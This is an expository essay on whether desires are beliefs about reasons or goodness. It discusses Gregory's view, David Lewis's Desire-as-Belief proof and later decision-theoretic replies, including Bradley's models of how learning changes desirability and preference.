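In the book, Gregory prefers something like the stingy reply. A state counts as a belief about reasons if it plays the right role, which includes responding to reasoning about means and ends and to beliefs about what is good. Many animals have states that play only part of this role. He therefore denies that humans share a layer of primitive desires with other animals.

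This reply raises difficulties, especially about infants. A baby who cries for milk becomes a child who asks for it and then an adult who puts it on a shopping list. Gregory has to say that one kind of state replaced another, either at some point or over some vague period. He can make this more plausible by distinguishing the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, since someone on a religious fast might feel hungry without wanting to eat. But this distinction is hard to apply to a newborn. Sinhababu can say that the baby and the adult both have desires, and that the adult has many more beliefs to combine with them.

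### Weakness of will

Sally knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she goes on smoking. If her belief about those reasons were a desire, it seems that it should make her stop. Gregory replies that she does want to stop, and he thinks it would be incredible if she said that she preferred to go on. She lacks motivation because a desire can fail to produce as much motivation as it should, just as beer doesn't always make people drunk.

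Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, discusses a harder case from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Howard needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He admits that many more happy years would be worth more to him than avoiding injections, but injections horrify him and he refuses them. Sinhababu distinguishes the standing strength of a desire from its force at the moment of action. Howard's desire for a long life is stronger than his desire to avoid injections, but he imagines the needle far more vividly than he imagines being sixty, and vivid images amplify a desire's effects. It would be rational for him to have the injections, because that depends on the standing strengths of his desires, but he acts on the desire that has more force at the time. The same distinction explains how a sleeping smoker can want to quit more than he wants to smoke, even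 though a smoky room would make him light up.

Gregory and Sinhababu both distinguish how much someone wants a thing from how strongly that desire moves her at a given moment, so weakness of will is poor evidence for either view. It refutes only the cruder view that people always do what they judge best, or what they most want. Sinhababu's explanation is more informative because it predicts that people will err towards whatever is near and easy to picture. But Gregory could adopt it by saying that a vivid image increases the motivating effect of a belief about a reason.

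### Wanting what one thinks bad or pointless

Defining desires by reasons instead of goodness helps Gregory most with perverse desires. David Velleman's example is Satan, who wants to do things because they are evil. He presumably doesn't think they are good, but he may think that their being evil is a reason to do them. Likewise, someone consumed by guilt might want her life to go badly because she thinks she has reason to make it worse.

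The *Mind* reviewer has a better counterexample, adapted from an older one. Someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks just like a strawberry smoothie. She knows it would taste awful and is sure she has no reason to drink it, yet she feels strongly drawn to it. The look of the paint attracts her, so her desire isn't mere thirst.

Gregory could say that she also believes she has reason to drink the paint, but then her beliefs flatly contradict each other, and she doesn't seem that confused. Or he could deny that the attraction is a desire. He says something similar about a heroin addict who craves the drug even though she thinks she has very little reason to take it. He suggests she may have a weak desire with outsized effects, a wish to avoid withdrawal, and a compulsion that isn't a desire. This may well be true of addiction, but as Gregory excludes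 more strong attractions, his theory covers less of what people ordinarily call wanting.

A Humean can explain the attraction more easily. The woman wants a cold, sweet drink, and the vivid image of one in front of her intensifies that desire. Sinhababu gives the same kind of explanation for why visitors hesitate to step onto the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 2,000 feet above the ground. They know they are safe, but they are averse to heights, and the drop beneath their feet intensifies the aversion.

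### Desires that outlast a change of mind

Gregory replies to the point about lingering desires that beliefs linger too. In *Desire as Belief*, he imagines someone who has gone to yoga on Wednesdays for years and then stops going. She may still find herself thinking on a Wednesday that she has yoga that evening. A passenger who judges that flying is perfectly safe may still check whether the wings look wobbly. Similarly, a woman may conclude that she has no significant reason to meet her ex-boyfriend but keep finding herself thinking that she should. She has an irrational belief that she consciously rejects, and Gregory holds that this belief is a desire.

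The comparison shows that beliefs can be as stubborn as desires, which answers the simple objection that desires are too unruly to be beliefs. But the yoga belief goes away, at least for the evening, once she notices it, while the longing for the ex-boyfriend may not, and she might think the longing sad without thinking it a mistake. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and that his view implies we are systematically wrong to treat desires and beliefs so differently. McCormack prefers the theory that desires are like appearances, which often persist after we have stopped trusting them.

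### How strong a desire is

A belief is strong if the believer is confident of it, but a strong desire doesn't seem to be a confident one. Gregory agrees, and takes the strength of a desire to be how much *weight* the person believes the reason has. Someone who is certain that she has only a slight reason to eat a biscuit has a weak desire to eat it. The strength of a desire also differs from how often it comes to mind. Gregory says he wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, although he thinks about the sandwiches far more often.

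This also helps with conflicting desires. The philosopher Avery Archer objected that conflicting beliefs are normally irrational, whereas wanting both beer and good health is not. Gregory replies that the two desires compete without contradicting each other. There is something to be said for both beer and health, so both beliefs can be true.

The account is harder to accept when someone badly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the same money on food for a homeless person. If the strength of a desire is the weight she believes her reason has, she must think that she has more reason to buy the latte, and all else being equal it is rational for her to buy it. The *Mind* reviewer thinks this ties rationality too closely to desire. Many people in her position would say that they want the latte more but know that the other purchase is better supported. Gregory could answer that the latte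 is only more vivid or more motivating, but then we need an independent way to tell how much she wants it. A Humean needs one too, but his doesn't have to agree with her opinions about reasons. A further difficulty is how the confidence and the weight should change together as evidence comes in. The philosopher David Lewis turned this difficulty into a proof against views of this type.

### Valuing as a middle case

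Most of these objections rely on examples in which someone has an evaluative belief without the matching desire, or the reverse. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested in 2012 that clear examples may be rare. He thinks to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and feel in the ways people regard as typical of that belief. Someone who believes that gold is more valuable than molybdenum will trade molybdenum for gold, approve when others do so, and be happier to receive gold. But someone who values gold more, or wants it more, will act and react in nearly all the same ways.

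Schwitzgebel describes a neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan's choices and feelings consistently fitted this pattern, we could say that he wanted the truck more than the degree, that he valued it more, or that he believed it was more important. "Want" suggests impulse, "believe" suggests intellect, and "value" falls somewhere between them, but the three descriptions are usually true together, and only an unusual case would make one true without the others.

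Some counterexamples seem ordinary, however. A parent may believe it would be better for two children she doesn't know to survive a shipwreck than for her own daughter to survive, and still want her daughter to be saved instead. Schwitzgebel answers that she may not believe this in a less impartial sense of "better". Gregory can answer more clearly that she believes she has most reason to save her daughter.

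Schwitzgebel's position differs from both Gregory's and the dualist's. If beliefs and desires are overlapping patterns, the question of whether they are separate kinds has no sharp answer, and people like Kunal and the woman with the paint are borderline cases rather than proof of a boundary. But this depends on his theory of what attitudes are. A dualist who thinks beliefs and desires are separate internal causes of behaviour can accept that the patterns overlap, and explain this by saying that the two causes usually occur together.

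### Could beliefs be made of something like desire?

Some philosophers reverse the reduction and hold that judging that you ought to do something is a state like desire. Gregory objects that this fits judgements about oneself much better than judgements about others. If Jane thinks that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present, she needn't be inclined to do anything. A consistent egoist, who thinks that everybody ought to look after only themselves, may even judge that Jeff ought to exploit her, though she doesn't want him to.

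In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder extended this approach to ordinary factual beliefs, using a single motivational attitude he calls "being for" something. To think that stealing is wrong is, roughly, to be for blaming people for stealing. To believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. He examined what this sort of theory would require to explain how moral and factual claims can contradict each other and combine in one sentence. He concluded that it would require too much and is probably false.

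Schroeder's theory might fit the case of Jane and the birthday present, because she could be for blaming Jeff if he forgets. It fits the egoist less well, because she is unlikely to be for blaming Jeff if he fails to exploit her. Even if the theory were true, a version of the old distinction would remain, because being for proceeding as if it will rain, which makes a walker pack an umbrella, is different from being for rain, which makes a farmer pray for it.

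## Does decision theory rule out treating desires as beliefs?

Rosa has a vote when a philosophy department chooses between two candidates for a job. Neiss is an old friend of hers, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. Rosa votes for Meane, because she believes it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job.

David Lewis's 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's later book, opens with this choice. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief about what is good moved Rosa against all her desires. Lewis answers that desires can be warm, like the wish to have a friend as a colleague, or cold, like the wish to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can also move people to act.

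The two sides could keep redescribing such cases indefinitely, so Lewis turned to mathematics. He supposed that a rational agent's desires match her beliefs about what is good, and argued that such an agent couldn't learn from evidence in the standard way.

### Lewis's proof

For any proposition p, let p° be the proposition that p is desirable. Lewis's target, which he calls the Desire-as-Belief thesis, is that a rational agent always satisfies

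V(p) = P(p°)

where V(p) is the desirability of p. If Rosa is 60% confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job, she desires it to degree 0.6. Because probabilities stop at 1, desirability has to run from 0 (certainly not good) to 1 (certainly good). This isn't quite Gregory's view, since he takes a desire's strength to be the weight of a believed reason, but Lewis also gave a similar proof for a version with degrees of goodness.

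The 1988 proof is long and algebraic. Lewis published a simpler one in 1996, which uses the premise, now known as Invariance, that learning that p is true doesn't change the desirability of p. This follows from the usual formula for desirability if the agent's utilities stay fixed, because the formula's weights are probabilities given p, and learning p doesn't change those. When Rosa asks how good it would be if Meane got the job, she imagines that Meane has got it. If she then learns that Meane did get it, she is judging the same situation.

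The proof goes as follows:

1. Before Rosa learns anything, Desire-as-Belief gives V(p) = P(p°).
2. She learns p. By conditioning, her new credence in p° is P(p° | p).
3. Desire-as-Belief still holds, so her new desire for p is also P(p° | p).
4. By Invariance, her new desire for p equals her old one.
5. So P(p° | p) = P(p°).

The last line means that p and "p is desirable" are probabilistically independent, so nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, as Christian Piller puts it in *Doing What Is Best*. This already looks wrong. In Piller's example, John comes to a party only when he is in a good mood, and when he is in a good mood the party is a success. His arrival is therefore evidence that it is good that he came.

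A defender of the thesis might reply that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't have credences like these. Lewis's final step is to show that even if independence holds at the start, ordinary learning destroys it. Suppose Rosa gives the four possible combinations these probabilities:

| | Before | After learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is desirable | 0.3 | 0 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not desirable | 0.2 | 2/7 (about 0.29) |
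| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be desirable | 0.3 | 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be desirable | 0.2 | 2/7 (about 0.29) |

At first, the probability that Meane's appointment is desirable is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Given that Meane gets the job, that probability is 0.3 / 0.5, which is also 0.6. So Rosa desires the appointment to degree 0.6, and would still do so after learning that it had happened.

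Then a colleague who knows the result, and who is a better judge of philosophers than Rosa, tells her only that it isn't both true that Meane got the job and that Meane's getting it would be good. Rosa crosses out the top row and divides the others by 0.7. Her credence that the appointment is desirable is now about 0.43, but her credence that it is desirable given that Meane gets the job is 0. If she then learns that Meane did get the job, Desire-as-Belief requires her desire for the appointment to fall to 0, while Invariance requires it to stay at 0.43.

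Other hints cause the same problem. If the colleague had said that at least one of the two was true, Rosa would have crossed out the bottom row. Her credence that the appointment is desirable would have risen to 0.75, but her credence that it is desirable given that Meane gets the job would have stayed at 0.6. The proof fails only for an agent who is already certain whether p is true or certain whether p is desirable. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, added another negative result, which also relies on Invariance.

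Lewis's longer proof from 1988 covers evidence that makes a proposition E more or less probable without making it certain. As E becomes more probable, the credence in p° changes linearly, while the desirability of p changes as one linear function divided by another, which usually gives a curve. The two can stay equal only if E makes no difference to p's probability or no difference to its desirability. If they always stayed equal, no evidence could change both p's probability and its desirability, but Lewis thinks some evidence plainly does. In his example, Frederic discovers that Stanley has been lying to some pirates about being an orphan. Frederic now thinks it more likely that the pirates will be angry with Stanley and, being moralistic, also more desirable.

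### What the proof would establish

If a desire is the same state as a belief of matching strength, the two strengths must be equal in every state of mind, so any mismatch would refute this version of the one-kind view. But a constant match wouldn't prove the view, since rationality might require two different states to match, as Smith allows. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, therefore treat the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, and argue that Humeans might want to accept it too.

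That makes Lewis's result more surprising. Piller thinks it proves too much. A rational egoist wants whatever she believes is good for her, and a reflective decision theorist wants to take the option she believes has the highest expected utility. If no belief could rationally require a desire, neither of them could follow her own theory. Piller takes this as a sign that the argument has a technical fault, and several philosophers have tried to find it.

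### Expected goodness

Huw Price illustrates the problem with an example in which he cares only about money and is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha. If she dies this year, he will inherit a fortune unless there is a recession. Agatha would hate to die while the markets are down, so she will try to stay alive if there is a recession. Suppose a recession has a probability of 1/2, and Agatha's chance of dying is 1/4 in a recession and 3/4 otherwise.

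Her death would be good only if there is no recession, so it seems Price should be 1/2 confident that it would be good. But the probability that there is no recession, given her death, is 3/4, and this is how much he should welcome the news that she will die. The two numbers differ even if no one learns anything.

Price proposed equating the desire for p with the probability that p is good *given p*, which is 3/4 here. Piller objects that someone who believes that whatever happens is good would then have to fully desire both p and not-p. He calls this inconsistent, but such a person may only be complacent. Lewis instead argued that Price's proposal amounts to equating the desire for p with the probability, given p, that something objectively good happens. Campbell (2017) says in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis did not try to refute this view, but thought it was the wrong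 sort of anti-Humeanism because it would give all rational agents the same ultimate goal.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, makes a more general proposal, that the desire for p should equal the *expected* goodness of p. To work this out, sort all possible worlds by how good they are and let G_g be the proposition that the world is good to degree g. Then

V(p) = Σ g × P(G_g | p), summed over all degrees g

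Suppose Rosa thinks that if Meane gets the job, there is a 30% chance the department will flourish, which would be good to degree 10, and a 70% chance it will quarrel, which would be good to degree 2. The expected goodness of hiring Meane is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Rosa believes no proposition to degree 4.4, so the strength of her desire is not the strength of any one belief. But it depends entirely on her beliefs about what will happen and how good it would be.

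Broome's formula is the standard formula for desirability with "goodness" in place of "utility", so it is consistent with decision theory. For the same reason, we can't use it to decide who is right about Hume. As Broome says, a Humean thinks people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and an opponent denies this, but both can use the formula.

Some opponents of Hume will want more than beliefs about how good complete worlds are. As Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, it is natural to think a person can also be moved by believing that giving *this* money to charity is good. One might try to account for such beliefs by saying that the probability of "p is good to degree g" always equals the probability, given p, that the world is good to degree g. Broome warns against this because another of Lewis's theorems shows that, except in trivial cases, no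 fixed proposition has a probability that equals a given conditional probability however the agent's credences change.

Campbell's own reply to Lewis faces a challenge from the same theorem. He argues that if Desire-as-Belief is true, the credence in p° must equal the credence, given p, that a good state of affairs obtains. Learning p then can't change the credence in p°, because that credence is already conditional on p. On this view, Lewis begged the question by treating p and p° as logically independent, as in Rosa's table. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could answer with the theorem about conditional probabilities, but says this would be a new argument resting on a disputed result. It would still be an argument against Desire-as-Belief, so Campbell's reply doesn't yet secure the thesis.

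Broome's proposal may also have a problem. Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* that the proposal can be combined with three other reasonable-looking conditions only in trivial cases.

### Letting "good" depend on the agent

Lewis's proof assumes that "p is desirable" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept the proof but call this assumption a loophole. The thesis Lewis argues against is that a single proposition, p°, matches the desire for p in every possible state of mind. Hájek and Pettit suggest that some proposition matches the desire in each state of mind, but that it can be a different proposition in different states.

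The word "here" refers to the kitchen when Rosa is in the kitchen and to the garden when she is in the garden. Some philosophers think "good" is similar. On James Dreier's view, for example, to call something good is to say that it accords with certain standards. The context determines these standards, and they may simply be the speaker's own. If they shift when she learns something, "p is good" expresses a different proposition from before. After the colleague's hint, the *old* proposition that Meane's appointment is desirable has a probability of 0.43 overall and 0 given the appointment, but Rosa's desire no longer has to match its probability.

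Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If a desire can be matched with a belief in any proposition, the thesis is nearly trivial. Rosa wants the appointment to degree 0.43, and she probably believes something to degree 0.43, perhaps about next week's weather, but nobody would call that a belief that the appointment is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories already make the meaning of evaluative words depend on the agent's state of mind. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, say that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. On this view, a doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence favours does the right thing, even if the patient turns out to be allergic. So when her credences change, what it takes for an act to be right changes too. Piller defends a similar view of "good". If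 the goodness of p is its expected goodness given my credences, then learning a relevant fact changes the content of my belief about p's goodness.

A problem with this view is that if Rosa says the appointment is good and her colleague says it isn't, each may be reporting on their own standards, so they no longer contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that people assume their minds work alike, so they take a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has gone wrong, which gives them something to argue about. This explains why the conversation is worth having, but Rosa probably thinks her colleague is wrong about Meane.

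If "good" just means "meets my standards", it also seems that Rosa's attitudes explain her belief, and not the other way round, which a Humean could accept. The proposal about "right" avoids this difficulty because the agent's credences can explain her belief about what is right without appeal to her desires.

### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "desirable" fixed and look instead at what the agent can learn. They describe each possible world as a pair of states, a factual one that settles things like who gets the job and an evaluative one that settles what is good or bad. An agent can be uncertain about both. Even if the facts settle what is good, as many philosophers believe, she may not know how.

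Bradley and List then suppose that the agent's credences about facts and about values are independent:

P(factual state and evaluative state) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

Rosa's original credences fit this pattern. She assigns probability 0.5 to Meane getting the job, 0.6 to this being desirable, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to both. With credences like these, no purely factual discovery changes any purely evaluative belief. Even if she learns who got the job, the salary, and how many people applied, her credence that the appointment is desirable stays at 0.6. Desire-as-Belief and Invariance therefore both hold, before and after she learns any of these facts.

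The colleague's hint caused trouble because "not both" links a factual claim to an evaluative one. Bradley and List's agent updates only on propositions that are purely factual or purely evaluative, so it never updates on this one. Williams also thinks the natural way to resist Lewis is to question which propositions an agent can learn. Even if learning always works by conditioning, it doesn't follow that an agent could rationally learn *any* proposition and nothing else.

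Most things people want could turn out better or worse, so factual news affects whether they are desirable. If Rosa learned that Meane bullied students, she would think the appointment less desirable. Bradley and List therefore regard the thesis as most defensible when it applies only to *complete* factual states. A state in which the department hires a brilliant bully and one in which it hires a brilliant, kind person each have a fixed probability of being desirable, and news about bullying changes only how likely each state is to be actual.

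In this model, the agent's final values are all beliefs about what is good, but learning facts never changes them, as a dualist would expect.

But in this model, learning a fact can't change how confident someone is that something is good. Suppose Rosa learns that a friend whose judgement she trusts has come to think solitude is good in itself. Rosa could reasonably become a little more confident that solitude is good because of this fact about her friend, but not if her credences had Bradley and List's form. Bradley and List needed only one non-trivial case in which the thesis and Invariance are consistent, and they found one. They don't claim that facts and values can always be separated in this way.

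### Does Invariance conflict with the theory Lewis used?

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that Lewis's premise, Invariance, is inconsistent with the standard version of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the framework Lewis worked in.

A tautology is a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "Meane gets the job or doesn't". Jeffrey gives it a constant desirability, usually 0, because learning it is no news at all. His theory also implies that for any proposition p,

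V(tautology) = V(p) × P(p) + V(not-p) × P(not-p)

As p becomes more probable, the last term shrinks towards zero and V(p) approaches the desirability of the tautology. They are equal once the agent is certain of p. So learning that something good is true must lower its desirability to the neutral point, and Invariance is false.

Suppose a friend is having an operation with a 50% chance of success, and you assign success a desirability of +10 and failure −10. If the surgeon then tells you that the chance is 90%, success falls to +2 and failure to −18, which keeps the probability-weighted average at 0, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−18) = 0. If you become certain of success, its desirability falls to 0. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome news would be. You would hardly celebrate hearing something you already knew, but you would be devastated to hear the opposite. Stefánsson and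 Bradley add that people will pay to make something true only while they think it might be false, and that Socrates, in Plato's *Symposium*, says that people desire only what they lack.

In this example, though, the gap between success and failure stays at 20 and only the zero point moves. If we leave the zero point where it was and let the tautology's desirability vary, Invariance holds again. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey himself and James Joyce, another leading decision theorist, accept a thesis that implies Invariance. The conflict therefore depends on how one sets the scale. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge that the shift is in the numerical representation and needn't change how the agent ranks worlds, so it isn't a value update.

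Holding the tautology's desirability fixed also does little to save the original thesis. If everything an agent is certain of has the same desirability, then by Desire-as-Belief she must be equally confident that each of these things is good. Someone who has just learned that her friend has recovered and that her car has been stolen would have to think the theft as likely to be good as the recovery. That is absurd if "good" has its ordinary meaning. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid such results by letting the content of propositions about goodness change as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do.

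Lewis also argued separately that his opponents were committed to Invariance. He said that a fully specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and that we judge the possibility by that hypothesis, not by our actual opinions. By that standard, if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer horribly forever, that would be good, even though we are sure that pain isn't good. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this argument requires possibilities that include claims about their own goodness. Someone who accepts "it would be good if it rained" needn't accept "it would be good if it were good that it rained", let alone a complete description of the world that includes a claim that the world so described is good. Bradley and List's model has no such propositions.

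### Two friends overboard

Stefánsson and Bradley still think the simple thesis is false, for a reason independent of Invariance. In their example, you are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so by Desire-as-Belief your desire that she be saved is close to 1. But you find saving both about twice as desirable, so your desire for that would have to be close to 2, and no credence can be higher than 1.

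Saving both friends is "twice as desirable" as saving one if you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving both or neither. To keep these preferences, you would have to be at most 50% confident that saving Ann would be good. If six friends fell in and you cared about them equally, you could be at most one-sixth confident that saving any one of them would be good.

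The example counts against any version of the thesis on which things are either good or not good, with no degrees in between, including Hájek and Pettit's. It doesn't count against Broome's proposal, which allows degrees of goodness. If saving neither friend is good to degree 0, saving one to degree 1 and saving both to degree 2, the expected goodness of saving both is 2. Stefánsson and Bradley also defend a version of Desire-as-Belief with degrees of goodness, where an agent's desire for p is the average of the degrees to which p might be good, weighted by the agent's credence in each. They argue that both proposals survive as long as the propositions about goodness can change their content.

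### Could causal decision theory help?

Jeffrey's formula weights each world by its probability *given* p, so it treats p as evidence. Causal decision theory weights each world by the probability that it would be actual if p were true. These weights often differ. For example, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived.

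Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggest that his opponents could escape by adopting causal decision theory. It seems odd to want something all things considered, have the power to bring it about, and rationally choose not to. So if causal decision theory is the right guide to choice, perhaps it should also measure desire. (They mention two other possible escapes: that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, and that decision theory isn't expressive enough to state the anti-Humean view.)

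Invariance fails on the causal measure, as Newcomb's problem shows. One box contains £1,000, and a second, closed box contains either £1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone. Suppose you think you are equally likely to do either, so your credence that the million is there is 50%. Your choice can't affect what is in the closed box, so the causal value of taking both is 0.5 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £501,000. If you then learn that you will take both, your credence in the million drops to 1%, and the causal value of taking both drops to £11,000.

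Williams replies that the proof can be rebuilt by comparing two agents. The second agent's actual credences are those the first has when she supposes, counterfactually, that p is true. Supposing p again would not change these credences, so both agents desire p equally. If both satisfy Desire-as-Belief, then the first agent's credence in p° is the same whether or not she supposes that p is true. This is Lewis's independence result, with counterfactual supposition in place of learning.

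Whether it leads to a contradiction depends on how such suppositions work. Some causal decision theorists set the weights by objective chances. For an agent who knew all the chances, p and p° would then have to be independent in chance, and the calculation with "not both" or "at least one" applies to chances as it did to Rosa's credences. Others use hypotheses about what causally depends on what. An agent who is certain which of these hypotheses is true has ordinary conditional probabilities, so Lewis's original proof applies to her.

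The thesis survives on Joyce's version, known as imaging, if the weights come from the probabilities of statements of the form "if p were true, this would happen". We can then read "p is desirable" as "if p were true, things would go well". The probability of that statement stays the same when we suppose p, so its independence from p is permanent and harmless.

Williams rejects this version because he thinks it leads to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which you flip a fair coin a billion times. You go to hell if every flip lands heads, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one sweet. On some theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, it is simply true that if you flipped the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. So an agent who used imaging would ignore the risk of hell and play for the extra sweet.

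This is a serious objection to combining imaging with those theories of counterfactuals, and Williams expects a similar problem whenever imaging disagrees with the chances. But his argument from chances has a weak point, because it is unclear whether a claim like "solitude is good in itself" has an objective chance strictly between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, an agent who knew all the chances would be certain whether the claim was true, and the contradiction wouldn't arise. Either way, causal decision theory doesn't help with Ann and Bob, since the causal value of saving both is also about twice that of saving one.

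### Three claims that cannot all be true

Bradley and List reduce the dispute to three claims:

- **Desire-as-Belief:** the desire for p always equals the credence that p is desirable.
- **Invariance:** learning that p is true never changes the desire for p.
- **Correlation:** p and "p is desirable" are sometimes correlated, either at the start or after the agent has learned something.

Humeans reject Desire-as-Belief, and so does Broome, although he lets an agent's beliefs about goodness determine her desires in another way. Someone who adopts Bradley and List's model rejects Correlation and has to say that learning facts never changes what a rational agent thinks is fundamentally good. Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance, as do those who follow Byrne and Hájek in measuring desire causally. Hájek and Pettit instead reject an assumption behind the three claims, that "p is desirable"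 expresses the same proposition throughout.

Bradley and List think anyone who accepts Correlation has good reason to give up Invariance. They imagine an athlete who jumps well but sprints badly, so she would like jumping to matter more than sprinting to being a good athlete. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might want the opposite.

The case of John and the party is less favourable to them. Before he arrives, the host can ask how good it would be if he came, knowing that he comes only in a good mood. She already rates this highly, and his arrival gives her no reason to change her rating. That rating is what Lewis means by desirability, and Invariance is true of it. But she can also ask how likely it is that John's company would be good tonight, when for all she knows he is at home in a bad mood. That probability is lower, and it rises when he walks in.

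## Does learning a fact change what an agent values?

The host's rating of John's company is a judgement about what the party would be like *if* he came. Conditional judgements can also show why someone's preferences have changed. Suppose the walker's utility for the hike has fallen from 8 to 4, while the museum is still worth 6, so the walker now chooses the museum. A forecast may have raised the chance of rain from 20% to 60%, while the walker still rates a dry hike at 10. Or the chance of rain may still be 20%, but the walker likes hiking less and now rates a dry hike at 5.

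| | Before | Rain more likely | Hiking less enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Utility of a dry hike | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Utility of a wet hike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the hike | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the museum | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who only saw the walker enter the museum couldn't tell which of these had happened, but they could ask the walker how good a dry hike would be. The answer is still 10 if only the odds of rain have changed, and 5 if the walker has gone off hiking. The walker needn't answer in numbers, because the ranking differs too. If the day were certain to be dry, a walker who had only heard the forecast would still choose the hike over the museum, but one who had gone off hiking would not. The test can mislead if the description "dry hike" leaves out something the walker cares about, as "wet hike" left out catching a cold.

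### How a change of belief moves desirability

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, learning E gives A the desirability that "A and E" had before. So anyone who knew the walker's old credences and desirabilities, and what the walker had learned, could calculate every new desirability. They wouldn't need to ask whether the walker's tastes had changed, because the rule assumes they haven't.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, prefers a rescaled version of the rule:

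V_new(A) = V_old(A and E) − V_old(E) + V_old(T)

Bradley keeps the desirability of T, a tautology, constant. If the forecast made the walker's day as a whole 2 points worse, Bradley would add 2 to the unscaled values of the hike, the museum and everything else. This moves only the zero point, as in the example of the friend's operation, so it isn't a value update.

Bradley distinguishes two ways beliefs affect desirability. Sometimes the agent learns what an option would lead to. Someone who hears that red wine protects against heart attacks, and that white doesn't, may come to prefer red. In other cases the agent learns about the circumstances. Bradley plans to take his children to the park if he gets away from work early. He doesn't like the park in the rain, so a forecast of a dry afternoon makes getting away early more attractive, though no more likely.

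Often people don't become certain of anything. The walker might glance at some clouds and become 40% confident of rain, which makes the hike worth 6, the same as the museum. Jeffrey generalised conditioning to such cases, and Bradley extends the generalisation to desirabilities. If the experience changes the credences in some mutually exclusive possibilities E₁ to Eₙ, one of which must be true, then

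V_new(A) = V_old(A and E₁) × P_new(E₁ | A) + … + V_old(A and Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ | A) − k

The constant k is the same for every A. It measures how much better or worse the world is than the agent expected.

Changes of this kind are reversible as long as no possibility drops to probability zero. If the clouds clear and the walker's credence in rain returns to 20%, the value of the hike returns to 8. This suggests another way to tell whether someone's beliefs or values have changed. If new information lowered the value of the hike only by changing the odds, withdrawing that information should restore it. If the walker has instead stopped liking hiking, there is no such information to withdraw.

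### When learning does more than inform

Bradley's rule works only if the agent's conditional preferences stay the same. Bradley would take white wine to a dinner party if he knew the hosts were serving fish, and red if he knew they were serving meat. When he phones and hears that it will be fish, he should adopt the preference he already had for that case. He argues that how strongly he believes they will serve fish should not affect which wine he would want if they did.

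But the phone call could also affect him in some other way. Bradley's examples are learning what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily, and learning that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. A walker who discovers that a path is slippery by nearly falling off it might dread hills from then on, even in conditions she knows to be safe. She has learned a fact and her final values have changed, but the fact was not her reason for the change, since she could have read it on a sign and felt no dread.

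Bradley sets such cases aside because he is describing only the rational effects of learning. He also doubts that even these effects always leave conditional attitudes unchanged. For example, learning that a man is taking the bus may suggest that he knows it is reliable, and so make it less likely that he will be late if he takes it. If such counterexamples are real, Bradley suggests, his theorem shows when the rule applies, but not that people should always follow it. The rule describes agents whose final values stay fixed. It doesn't establish whether real people are like that, so we can't cite it as evidence that learning never changes final values.

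### Three models of a changed preference

A later paper, *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009), compares three models that differ in what they allow to vary.

- **Classical conditioning:** only the agent's information changes. The walker hears a forecast.
- **Jeffrey conditioning:** the agent's prior beliefs can change too. With no new data, the walker might reconsider how often mornings like this one turn out wet.
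- **Generalised conditioning:** fundamental desires can change as well. The walker might go off hiking.

The general model also covers changes of taste that leave beliefs unchanged. The value of an option then changes by the sum of the changes in value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the option. The dry hike lost 5 points and was 80% likely, so the hike as a whole lost 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and fell from 8 to 4.

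Bradley showed that generalised conditioning can represent *any* change from one coherent state of mind to another, given a suitable choice of possibilities. The model can therefore describe a person whose final values change every morning as easily as one whose final values never change. The classical model is more restrictive, since it allows only new information to change what people prefer.

### Tastes as fixed as the Rocky Mountains

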